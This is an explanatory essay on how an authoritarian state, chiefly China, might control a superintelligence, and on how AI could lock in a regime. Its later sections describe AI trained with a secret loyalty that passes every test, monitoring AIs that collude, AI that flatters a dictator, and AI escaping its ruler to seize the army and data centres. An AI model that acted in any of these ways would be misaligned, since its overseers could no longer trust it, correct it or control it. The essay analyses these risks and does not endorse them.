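# Authoritarian ideology and state control of superintelligence: the case of China

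## What is state control of superintelligence, and why would the controller's ideology matter?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, including science, military planning and persuasion. No such system exists yet. A nearer milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans. Chinese officials and companies often use the equivalent Chinese term more loosely, for any AI that handles many kinds of task. A state controls a superintelligence when its government decides what the system works on, who may use it and when it stops.

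Governments hold very different beliefs, but rival powers and reluctant officials usually limit how far they can act on them. An obedient superintelligence could remove much of that resistance. In the extreme case, it would give the government that controlled it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate every rival. That government's own aims and habits would then be the main limit on what it did. The extreme case may never happen. If several countries develop similar systems at about the same time, each government's ideology would still shape life inside its borders but matter much less beyond them.

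In an authoritarian state, citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections, and no independent courts or media constrain the rulers. A totalitarian state also tries to direct private life and belief. China is authoritarian. Mao's China was also totalitarian by this definition, but whether Xi Jinping's China is totalitarian is disputed, and the answer seems to differ between Shanghai and Xinjiang. China is the main case here because no other authoritarian state has AI developers so close to the American frontier.

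### Can anyone control it, and who should?

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or controllers intend. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of those in charge and nobody can stop or correct them. Neither definition requires the intended goals to be good, so a system that faithfully helps a secret police force hunt dissidents counts as aligned.

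Arguments about China and AI often conflate the question of whether anyone can control a superintelligence with the question of who should. One example is *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a thread on the web forum LessWrong (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party, USG for the US government). The original poster doubted the whole idea of a national race, but accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the interest of whichever great power built it. He then asked why so many Americans take for granted that an American AGI would be better. Many of the replies compared the two governments, citing Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Trump and inequality. One commenter pointed out that they had skipped an earlier question, which is whether a nation's AI labs are likely to produce an aligned superintelligence for its leaders to use.

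How much weight each question deserves depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Someone who expects loss of control will think the choice between Beijing and Washington mostly unimportant, except where it affects how fast each side builds and whether anyone listens to warnings. The choice of controller is nearly the whole problem for someone who expects alignment to work. A government can also look good on one question and bad on the other. If it were terrified of losing power, it might insist on slow development and reliable off switches, which would help with control but would not show that it would use the system well afterwards.

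Something like this may already be visible in Beijing. In *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego who collects biographical data on the Chinese elite. Shih cited a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier responsible for science and technology. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding argued that China should invest in AI but could not go all out without knowing what the brakes were. Shih interpreted this as fear that some actor, outside the Party or inside it, would use AI to usurp the Party's power. The remark could also be read as concern about runaway AI. Both readings could be right, since the same controls might stop a rogue system and a political rival.

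### Three routes to state control

A government could build the system itself. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the atomic bomb. A state laboratory would give the government direct command and some hope of secrecy. But in both the United States and China, the people who know how to train frontier models mostly work for companies, so a state project would have to recruit them or start well behind those companies.

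The state could instead wait for a company to succeed and then seize it, along with its chips, its staff and the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the system). Governments of every kind have seized firms they thought vital. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months and he gave the mills back. In February 2018 Chinese regulators took over Anbang, one of the country's largest insurers, and ran it for two years with no comparable challenge in court. Both governments can seize companies, but a seizure is much harder to reverse in China.

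Or the government could leave companies in private hands and command them through law and through a presence inside them. This is closest to how China works now. Its Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Party organisations to operate, and the Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more Party members work. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The state can also gain influence through small shareholdings. In 2021, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and gained a board seat. None of this proves that the Party directs research day to day. A Party branch in a private firm may ordinarily do little beyond organising study sessions, but it is valuable to the Party because it will already be in place if an unusual situation arises.

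Democratic governments also command companies, through contracts, export controls and emergency laws, but the companies can sue and their employees can object in public. In 2018 Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse.

In China, the most likely path is probably that the state begins by commanding AI firms and gradually takes them over. The country's best models come from firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the state has little reason to start from scratch. Officials could tighten their control over a leading laboratory step by step, using powers they already have, and outsiders might therefore never see a moment of seizure.

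### How China is governed

The Party stands above the state. Party bodies set the direction of ministries, courts and legislatures and choose their senior officials. In each province the Party secretary outranks the governor, and the army answers to the Party through its Central Military Commission. Xi Jinping has held the top post, general secretary, since 2012, and is also state president and chairman of the military commission. The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior leaders, ranks below him. Its seven-member Standing Committee is formally the top decision-making group.

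In the interview, Shih thought China's system was more centralized than its public spending makes it look. Local and provincial governments do about 85% of that spending, by an estimate Patel cited, compared with roughly half in the United States. But Beijing took over the most lucrative tax in 1994 and nearly all the others since, and it returns the money with conditions attached. Provinces kept some independence by selling land until, by Shih's account, the central government ended the land market in 2022.

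Power has also moved upwards within the leadership, largely through leading small groups. These are Party committees, some now called commissions, that bring together the ministers and provincial heads relevant to one policy area under a senior chairman. Previously, the Standing Committee debated major decisions, and its members, who were notionally equal in rank, sometimes overruled the general secretary. Xi has shifted most decisions to leading groups that he chairs, where at most one other member has comparable standing. Staff give him a briefing book of options, and he chooses. Shih told Patel that a Politburo member who is slow to act on one of Xi's preferences now risks a purge, whereas he would once have had some autonomy in his own field.

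AI policy fits the pattern. Ding runs the Central Science and Technology Commission, so a large national AI project would probably fall to him. But Shih expected AI to stay mainly with the cybersecurity commission, which Xi chairs, because the Party cares most about the security side of AI.

Shih draws on officials' careers, published speeches and conversations with people who have lectured to the Politburo. No outsider has transcripts of the leading groups' meetings, so the claim that nobody in them argues with Xi is plausible but inferred from rank and from purges. It also describes how one leader rules, and a successor might rule differently.

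### Three channels from ideology to outcome

Most obviously, a controller's ideology matters because it shapes what the controller wants. Patel asked Shih why an educated leadership had persisted for so long with Zero-COVID, the policy of suppressing every outbreak by lockdown and mass testing. Shih blamed an instinct to preserve power rather than ignorance, since expert advice has many ways to reach the top. In his account, the leadership will reject even a policy that would save lives and leave the Party safely in office if it means, say, more independent scientists. This is one scholar's explanation of a policy that had other motives too, and the early lockdowns arguably saved many lives. If he is right, though, a controller with this instinct would have a superintelligence put the controller's power above public welfare, while also pursuing whatever else its doctrine commits it to.

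A controller's ideology also shapes what developers train the AI to say and do. Chinese rules of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of twelve values, and a Chinese chatbot will typically refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 or repeat the official line. Developers do this by filtering training data, rewarding approved answers and blocking prohibited answers that the model still produces. Censorship of a chatbot is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a refusal to discuss 1989 does not show how a model would behave if it ran a police database. But developers could use the same methods to train a superintelligence. If training can instil political dispositions at all, a system that advises ministers or designs its own successor would act on those dispositions in its work, possibly after the people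 who chose them had changed their minds.

It also matters who may correct the controller. If nobody in the leading groups will contradict Xi, an error of his lasts until he notices it himself. Commenters in the LessWrong thread argued that in the United States, voters, judges and a free press can all interfere. One cited the suppression of information about the origins of COVID as a sign that the world would hear less about AI accidents in China. Another replied that top laboratories publish little wherever they are, and called the two countries equally opaque. That reply is fair about laboratories but weaker about governments, because a journalist or a legislator can expose what an American company would rather hide.

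A government can be well informed without being good at correcting its mistakes, and China's may be quite well informed. Shih thought Xi was probably better prepared on policy than American leaders, because Chinese experts brief the top leadership all the time. He said that when outside scholars lecture to the Politburo, the questions afterwards are unscripted, and the remarks Xi then makes become policy. Patel replied that the American system can, at least in theory, survive a leader who is not up to the job.

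Correction probably matters most of the three channels, because it can repair the other two. A country whose government has poor aims and a badly trained AI may still recover if someone can remove the government or make it listen. Superintelligence also threatens correction more directly than it threatens the other two channels. Officials who stall and soldiers who might refuse an order provide much of the correction that authoritarian rulers receive today, and an obedient AI could replace both.

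### How close Chinese AI is to the American frontier

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly four to seven months, and perhaps by more, depending on the measure. The newest direct comparison of general ability comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its data, which end in December 2025, show Chinese models trailing by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months. This is only a related measure, though many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. More recent estimates cover only skill at cyberattacks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed closed models by six to seven months, while The Straits Times'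 *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a US government estimate of about four months for the same model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed two slightly older Chinese systems in July. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and cautioned against drawing inferences about other abilities. That estimate may already be out of date. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run, but it gave no Chinese result for comparison.

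Headlines about China closing the AI gap with the United States are mostly based on test scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, from October, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. Near the top of a test, a two-point difference can represent many months of work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, quotes a broader index on which the leading American model had 65 points and the leading Chinese model had 47. The same article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because Washington has tightened access to rented chips and American firms have become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' outputs. This is a forecast, and estimates of the gap have both risen and fallen within a single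 year.

Even if American companies stay ahead, a lag of months leaves open the question of Party control. A commenter in the LessWrong thread observed that the more realistic choice is usually between an American AGI with a Chinese one three to six months behind it and an American AGI with a Chinese one six to twelve months behind, rather than between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. Whether the difference would matter depends on how much whoever is ahead could do with a few months' head start, and on whether anyone could undo it afterwards.

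## How could AI make a regime and its values permanent?

Lock-in means that a regime or a set of values has become impossible or very difficult to change. A regime can stay in power while its values change. The Chinese Communist Party kept power when Mao died in 1976, but within a few years Deng Xiaoping had abandoned much of what Mao stood for. The fear is that superintelligence could preserve both the regime and its values.

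Well before the current wave of AI, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, asked how long tyranny could last. In highlights from a book chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's ended in under thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. He asked whether this was inherent or accidental. If totalitarianism never lasts, a permanent version is not much of a threat, but if those regimes merely had bad luck, later rulers could learn from their mistakes.

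### How dictators lose power

Most dictators who fall are brought down by people who work for them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, and a coup often just replaces one general with another. For totalitarian states, *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists war, resistance and failed succession plans as the typical causes of collapse.

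Nearly all of these routes depend on people who stop cooperating with the ruler, and AI matters to lock-in mainly because it could do those people's work.

**The ruler's death.** Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in about nine cases out of ten. But a ruler's death often changes how the regime uses its power. In a later discussion on Econlib, Caplan argued that revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so prospects stay bleak until the founding generation dies, but later dictators are generally much better. He thought China was amazingly lucky to get a pragmatist like Deng instead of a second Maoist fanatic.

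Caplan therefore called succession the key to longevity, but he saw a dilemma in it. A totalitarian state that coexists with freer ones must either expose its future leaders to the outside world, which tends to demoralise them, or fall dangerously behind. Advanced AI might offer a way out that Caplan did not discuss in those highlights. A state whose AI systems did its science would have less need to send clever young people abroad, and could keep its next generation of leaders ignorant of the outside world without falling behind.

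Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman went further in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), describing an institution that would not need like-minded successors. Written constitutions drift because each generation interprets them according to its own values. An AGI could hold the founders' aims in enough detail to apply them to cases the founders never thought about. Computers can store many copies of such a system and repair errors by comparing them. If the working version seemed to be drifting, its overseers, human or AI, could consult or restore an earlier copy. The paper concludes that it would be technically feasible for such an institution to pursue the same agenda for at least millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The paper does not forecast that anyone will do this.

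Before that paper, the idea had rather thin support. The blogger Holden Karnofsky had suggested that AI could lead to societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* he described his main treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy". He had no in-depth technical report to cite, only some informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper fills much of that gap on the engineering side but offers less on whether a real ruler would want such stability.

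There is some reason to doubt that AI would make a regime's values permanent. If a ruler keeps the power to change the AI's instructions, his heir or anyone who steals his credentials could use it to change the values. To lock his values in, he must give up that power, and then he cannot correct his own mistakes. Most dictators have preferred to remain able to change course. The Party would also have to choose whom the system should obey. If it were loyal to Xi Jinping personally, his death would leave it with no one to obey. Making it loyal to the office of general secretary would solve that problem, but the office would become a far bigger prize, and the winner could rewrite the values. An ageing leader who distrusts every possible heir may be more willing than a young one to make his values permanent.

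**Splits in the elite.** In October 1976, a month after Mao died, his designated successor Hua Guofeng had Mao's widow and her allies arrested. He could do this because the commander of the leadership's bodyguard unit sided with him. Both palace coups and a ruler's defence against them usually depend on a handful of people like that commander.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identified three dangers that arise when AI takes over such jobs. Leaders could openly build AI systems loyal to them personally and use them to replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passes every test but later acts for that person. And a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons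 design. The paper covers seizures of power in general, including in established democracies, where courts and legislatures add obstacles that a sitting dictator does not face.

A ruler already in office would want openly loyal AI but dread AI that was secretly loyal to someone else. An engineer or a security chief who corrupted the system could take over the whole state at once. Victor Shih interpreted the Chinese leadership's talk of brakes on AI as a fear of roughly this kind. Palace coups would still be possible with AI, but they would require fewer people, perhaps only one. The new ruler would then have the same tools to use against everyone else.

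Soldiers can block a crackdown by refusing orders, but refusal does not always work. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the hardliners' coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against the Tiananmen protesters, but other officers led the troops in, and the Party imprisoned him. Civilians are safer when many soldiers might refuse together, and a ruler can rarely be sure in advance that they won't. Armed drones and robots controlled by a single software system would remove that doubt, if they worked as intended.

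AI will probably automate office work, such as censorship and intelligence analysis, before machines can replace riot police. In the meantime, a ruler could use AI to watch the police, which is cheaper than replacing them and might achieve much of the same effect.

**Revolt.** Mass protests succeed when there are too many people to arrest and when strikes do more economic damage than the regime can bear. Protesters also need to organise, and police have never had enough staff to monitor everyone. The East German Stasi had about 90,000 employees and more than 150,000 informants for a population of 16 million, and it still could not read and understand everything. An AI system could read every message and flag the organisers before a crowd forms. Some evidence suggests that police purchases of facial-recognition AI have already reduced local protest in China. Strikes would also lose force,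 since a state that gets most of its income from AI systems and robots can ignore a walkout, as oil states can often ignore their taxpayers.

Such a regime might be less bloody than those of the twentieth century if it only wanted to stay in power. Caplan's chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008) puts civilian deaths under brutal governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China at over 100 million, and argues that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to hold on to power. In Caplan's account, most of it served to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants. People do not want to change that much, so rulers had to make harsh threats and carry them out on a massive scale to be believed. AI could make it easier to secure mere obedience, but also to remake people, through tutors and companions that work on each citizen from childhood. A ruler who wanted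 to remake people might then try again.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's regime, and in 1979 those of Idi Amin and Pol Pot. A decisive strategic advantage would remove this danger, though a regime can deter invasion without one, as North Korea already does with nuclear weapons against much stronger enemies. But rivals can also weaken a regime without invading, if its people can see that life elsewhere is richer and freer. For this reason, Caplan's highlights list "movement in the direction of world government" as the great political danger, alongside the technological danger of anything that solves the problem of succession. One reader objected in the comments on Econlib that a planned global democracy would deprive a would-be despot of the foreign enemies he needs as an excuse for extraordinary powers. That is a fair point about how despots rise, but it does not help much once one is in power,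 because there would be no outside country to remove him or take in refugees.

### What the arguments assume

Caplan makes no assumptions about AI. In his account, any technology that solved the problem of succession could make a regime permanent if outside competitors also disappeared. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he gave a modest estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more, and he acknowledged that this involved guesswork.

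In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. The world's research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, but by their estimate the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once the two totals are comparable, growth in the combined total would jump. Human deliberation would not speed up to match. In their example, if the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

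If AI greatly speeds up research, a government could acquire the tools of permanent rule before courts, rivals or its own officials had worked out how to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse count takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the great risks of such a period, separately from takeover by the AI itself. They do not think people can leave the problem for a later superintelligence to solve, since an agreement to share power may only be possible before anyone has won. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Their argument depends on AI speeding up research across the board. They accept that slow physical experiments would hold back some fields, and if those include weapons and robotics, rivals would have more time. The ruler, being human, would also have to make his own decisions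 in a hurry.

Lock-in by a ruler depends above all on the AI being aligned to that ruler. The arguments differ greatly in how well this alignment must work. In the coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, the AI must obey for the weeks or months it takes to seize power and disarm opponents. For a lasting dictatorship, it must keep obeying for decades, through upgrades and changes of leader, while clever people try to subvert it. For lock-in over millions of years, it must keep the same aims through every redesign, and some institution must keep checking that it does. Evidence that today's developers can make chatbots follow instructions most of the time is slightly relevant to whether an AI would obey during a coup, but barely relevant to whether it would keep the same aims for millions of years.

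### How much a small change in yearly risk matters

A simple calculation shows why lock-in theorists care about closing every route by which a regime could fall. Suppose a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year. Its chance of surviving *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With hypothetical values of 4% and 0.1% for *p*, its chance of surviving a century is about 2% and 90%, respectively.

| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
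|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | practically zero |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

AI could remove the main domestic threats to a regime without making it permanent. Suppose coups account for two percentage points of the 4% annual risk, revolts for one, and war and everything else for one. AI that eliminated coups and revolts would still leave an annual risk of 1%, and the regime would more likely than not fall within a century. To reduce the risk to 0.1%, the ruler must also deal with foreign enemies, accidents and whatever new dangers the AI brings.

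However, someone who gives equal odds to the 4% regime and the 0.1% regime should put the chance of survival for a century at about 46%, and for a thousand years at about 18%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the 0.1% regime, where the lock-in works. So a person who thinks permanent dictatorship is unlikely can still reasonably worry about it, provided the chance isn't tiny.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is weak. Regimes are more fragile at some moments, such as a succession, than at others. A state run by many copies of one AI system might also look extremely stable for fifty years and then fail everywhere at once because of a flaw that all the copies share. There is no historical record of such states from which to estimate *p*, so the low figures in the table only describe what lock-in would mean and are not evidence that anyone could achieve it.

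### Would a dictator's AI mislead him?

Dictators have trouble finding out what is going on, because citizens hide discontent that is dangerous to show and officials report what their superiors want to hear. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this problem worse, even though it can find patterns in the behaviour of millions of people without asking them anything. A system that learns from censored speech and doctored statistics will reproduce their distortions. Its answers look objective, so the ruler trusts them more than he would trust a nervous official. When he acts on them, his actions affect the next round of data. If police flood a district because a model rates it disloyal, they will record more offences there, and the model will rate it as even more disloyal.

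The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, using data on censorship in China. He found that AI became less accurate at identifying content to censor where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in times of crisis, when people reveal what they really think, and more data did not easily fix it. Material from the free world did improve the system. This fits Caplan's dilemma, because a regime that abolished the free world would lose its best source of honest data.

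A dictator's delusions are a good reason to expect bad government, but a much weaker reason to expect the regime to fall soon. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist, and the state took grain based on those reports. Tens of millions of people starved, but the Party stayed in power. Errors bring down a regime when someone is in a position to exploit them, and lock-in consists of removing those people. Delusion is therefore most dangerous to a dictator while he still has strong rivals. The Argentine junta, for example, lost power after it wrongly assumed that Britain would not fight for the Falklands in 1982.

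The problem might also be less severe for a superintelligence than for the models Yang studied. It could compare satellite images, electricity use and hospital records with the official figures, and a dictator could keep an uncensored version for his own use. The human obstacle would then be larger than the technical one. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, and the approval that counts would be the dictator's. Even a highly capable system may therefore learn to flatter him.

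### Agents that a state cannot punish

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), Scott Veitch, a legal theorist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term because they rely heavily on fear, which does not work on software. Police can detain a human dissident, threaten him and extract a confession. An autonomous AI agent can also break the law or act against the regime, but courts cannot try or imprison it, and it may copy itself or move across a border faster than any agency can follow. The regime cannot rely on the agent's loyalty to the nation or the Party either, because in Veitch's view an AI agent can only simulate such feelings.

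Veitch offers an argument rather than evidence, and some of it proves less than he thinks. States punish people because they cannot reprogram them, but the owner of an AI system can retrain it, delete it or cut off its chips, all of which are more thorough than prison. Nor does a ruler need sincere loyalty from an AI if simulated loyalty reliably produces the same behaviour. Veitch would answer that autonomous systems will develop in unpredictable ways that nobody can align. If he is right, the ruler is in serious trouble, but the cause is the failure of alignment, and the impossibility of punishment only removes a fallback. His argument is stronger for AI agents that the regime does not own, such as foreign ones or stolen copies running on hidden servers. Those could keep an opposition alive in a country where people no longer dare to form one.

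Veitch also raises a political difficulty. Unelected rulers often justify their power by delivering growth. If that growth comes from AI that makes workers redundant, the regime will have many disaffected citizens just as its old methods of managing them are becoming outdated. This may not matter much to a fully automated state, but it could matter a great deal during the transition, when millions have lost their jobs and the regime still relies on human riot police with unemployed relatives. Lock-in theorists tend to describe the finished system rather than the transition a regime must survive to reach it.

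### What if the ruler loses control?

The AI might not stay obedient. A dictator who replaces his generals and censors with AI removes people who might have disobeyed him, but those same people could have noticed the AI misbehaving and switched it off. If he keeps humans to check the AI, he still depends on them. He could have several AI systems monitor each other, but this helps only if they don't fail in the same way or collude. An attempt at lock-in therefore tends to raise the risk of losing control of the AI, and a hurried attempt during a power struggle would raise it most.

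If the regime that had cut its yearly risk of falling to 0.1% also faced a 1% yearly chance that its own AI would turn on it or fail catastrophically, its chance of lasting a century would drop from about 90% to about 33%. To justify the bargain on survival alone, a ruler would need to be extremely confident that the AI was aligned. But dictators do not always calculate this way, and one who expects a coup next month may accept a danger that is ten years away.

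This is the strongest of the three objections to the idea that a dictator could make his own rule permanent. But if the AI escapes the ruler's control and keeps the army, the police and the data centres he handed to it, citizens do not get their freedom back. The AI's values might become permanent instead, and those need not resemble the Party's or anyone else's.

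## What does the Party's ideology commit it to?

If the Party kept a superintelligence under control, its leaders would have to decide what to use it for. The Party's constitution, which is separate from the Chinese state's, is the nearest thing they have to a written list of aims. The current text dates from October 2022, and Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published it in English as *Constitution of the Communist Party of China* (2023). Successive leaders have added their own ideas and mostly kept those of their predecessors, so its parts do not fit together well. An official can find support in it for both markets and public ownership, or for both social harmony and class struggle. To predict what the Party would do with a superintelligence, it helps to know which aims it prioritizes when they conflict.

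### The doctrine, and what it implies for superintelligence

Marxism-Leninism starts from Marx's theory that growing productive capacity drives societies through stages towards communism, in which classes disappear. Lenin added that a disciplined party must lead the workers there. The Chinese Party still calls communism its "highest ideal and ultimate goal", but it places China in a "primary stage of socialism" that it expects to last more than a century, so officials now in office have to do little to pursue the goal.

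Superintelligence could make the goal of communism more pressing. If machines produced almost everything, scarcity would no longer be a reason for delay, and a sincere Marxist might want the state to own the machines and share out what they make. The Party's present rule for sharing, which is mainly "distribution according to work", would be little help if most people had no work. So the doctrine favours public control of the AI but leaves open who would benefit. It more clearly implies that the Party would keep power. Engels expected the state to wither away under communism, but the Party writes of being able to "forever stand at the forefront of the times".

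**The Four Cardinal Principles**, which Deng Xiaoping laid down in 1979, are the socialist path, the people's democratic dictatorship, the leadership of the Party, and Marxism-Leninism with Mao Zedong Thought. A people's democratic dictatorship is supposed to give democratic rights to "the people" and use force against their enemies. According to The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*, an essay on China and AI, the state constitution forbids anyone to contest the four principles. A Party that followed them could not let a superintelligence organise competitive elections, even if the system had concluded that elections would make Chinese people better off.

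The Party's principles would permit it to police enemies, but they don't define who the enemies are. The Party tells its members to "strictly distinguish" conflicts with enemies from conflicts among the people, but offers no test. In 1957 it invited intellectuals to criticise it, and within months it had branded hundreds of thousands of people as rightists. An AI that sorted citizens into the two groups would apply whatever standard the leadership had last given it.

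**Party leadership over everything** extends to "all areas of endeavor in every part of the country" and is "absolute" over the army. Taken literally, this forbids a company, a ministry or a general to run a superintelligence independently. It also forbids the AI to govern on its own authority, which gives the leadership a doctrinal reason to keep humans in charge. The Party promises to act within the law, but no independent court can hold it to that. Members who disagree with a policy may appeal as far as the Central Committee, but they must carry out the policy in the meantime. If the policy is an order to a fast and powerful AI, the AI may carry it out before the appeal is decided.

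The Party also claims to have "no special interests of its own" beyond those of the people. If that were true, the Party's interests and the public's could never conflict. A superintelligence that accepted the claim would not recognize any order as helping the Party at the public's expense, so it would have no grounds for refusing such an order.

Xi Jinping Thought entered the Party constitution in 2017. It is more a political programme than a philosophy, and its central aim is national rejuvenation, which means recovering the wealth and standing that China lost after the Opium War of 1840. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* summed it up as "nationalist ends tied with Leninist means". The Party wants China to be a "great modern socialist country" by the middle of this century and to unify with Taiwan.

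A leadership with these aims would use a superintelligence to advance science, industry and weapons, and very probably to gain control of Taiwan. It might use the system to plan an invasion, or to make one unnecessary through blockade, cyberattack or persuasion. The Party also promises to oppose "hegemonism", which would rule out dominating other countries, but nothing holds the Party to that promise. Rejuvenation has a target date but no agreed measure of success, so a leader could always decide that China was not yet strong enough.

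**The holistic approach to national security**, which Xi proposed in April 2014, extends security beyond armies and spies to the economy, public health, food and technology. The government white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (Foreign Languages Press, 2025) describes the approach as "centered on the safety of the people, grounded in political security". In practice, political security means the survival of Party rule. The English text requires that the Party's leadership and the socialist system "remain intact". The Chinese wording is closer to "do not change colour", and "changing colour" is an old Communist phrase for abandoning socialism.

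Officials could cite this approach to justify using a superintelligence to detect dissent early or to block foreign influence, since the white paper accuses hostile forces in the West of "infiltration and sabotage". They could also cite it to justify holding the system back, because the white paper lists AI among the technologies that bring unpredictable risks to national security and social stability. A leader could invoke security to stop an AI for fear that it would rebel or serve a rival in the Politburo, or to speed up its development for fear of American superiority. Almost anything can count as a security matter, so the approach commits the Party to little beyond putting its own rule before other goods.

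**Technology as a productive force** is the part of the doctrine that makes the Party keen on AI. Marxists count technology among the forces that drive history, and Deng called science and technology the primary productive force, a phrase still in the Party constitution. The Ideas Letter's essay finds the same attitude in the reformer Kang Youwei, who argued in the last years of the empire that Europe owed its strength to material power rather than philosophy. Under Mao, the Party put ideology above science and persecuted scientists, but nothing in its present doctrine would make officials reluctant to automate research or industry.

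But Marxists also expect politics to change when production does. The Party commits itself to reforming whatever in the "superstructure" (Marx's term for politics, law and culture) no longer suits the productive forces. Superintelligence might change production more than anything since the Industrial Revolution, so an orthodox Marxist should expect enormous political change, perhaps including the end of one-party rule. The Four Cardinal Principles forbid that conclusion, which means the Party has already decided to put its own rule above Marx's theory of history where the two conflict.

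### Does the Party follow its doctrine or use it as an excuse?

It is hard to tell a believer from a cynic in the Chinese leadership. According to Party doctrine, China's survival depends on Party rule, so an official who believes the doctrine and one who only wants to keep his job will usually do the same thing. The most useful cases are those in which control and economic growth conflicted, because the leadership had to give up some of one for the other.

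In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly accused Chinese regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later they halted the share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, which was about to raise more than $34 billion. Over the following year regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it had listed in New York. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

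Some of this was ordinary regulation. Ant had arranged an enormous volume of loans while risking little of its own capital, and American and European authorities were pursuing their own technology giants at the time. The treatment of Ma looks more like the Party protecting its power against a rich and outspoken man. Neither explanation fits the tutoring companies well, which threatened nobody's hold on power. Xi's campaign for "common prosperity" and official worry about the cost of raising children do explain that ban. It destroyed most of an industry that had employed millions of people, so at least here the leadership seems to have accepted real economic harm for something it believed in.

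Officials began to reassure the companies in 2022, when growth was weak. Ma had given up control of Ant by February 2025, when Xi met him and other leading entrepreneurs. The Party had accepted large losses to show that it could discipline the country's richest companies, and it relented once they had submitted and it needed them. A laboratory close to superintelligence would be a far more dangerous rival than Ant, so the leadership might well accept a long delay to be sure of controlling it.

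The zero-Covid policy ended much more abruptly. Its early success had let the Party argue that its system valued lives more than Western governments did. By 2022 the more contagious Omicron variant had made the policy very expensive. Shanghai's 25 million people spent about two months in lockdown, and the economy grew by 3% that year against a target of about 5.5%. Xi still defended zero-Covid at the Party congress in October. In late November a fire killed ten people in Ürümqi. Many Chinese blamed lockdown barriers for the deaths, and protests broke out in cities across the country. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions.

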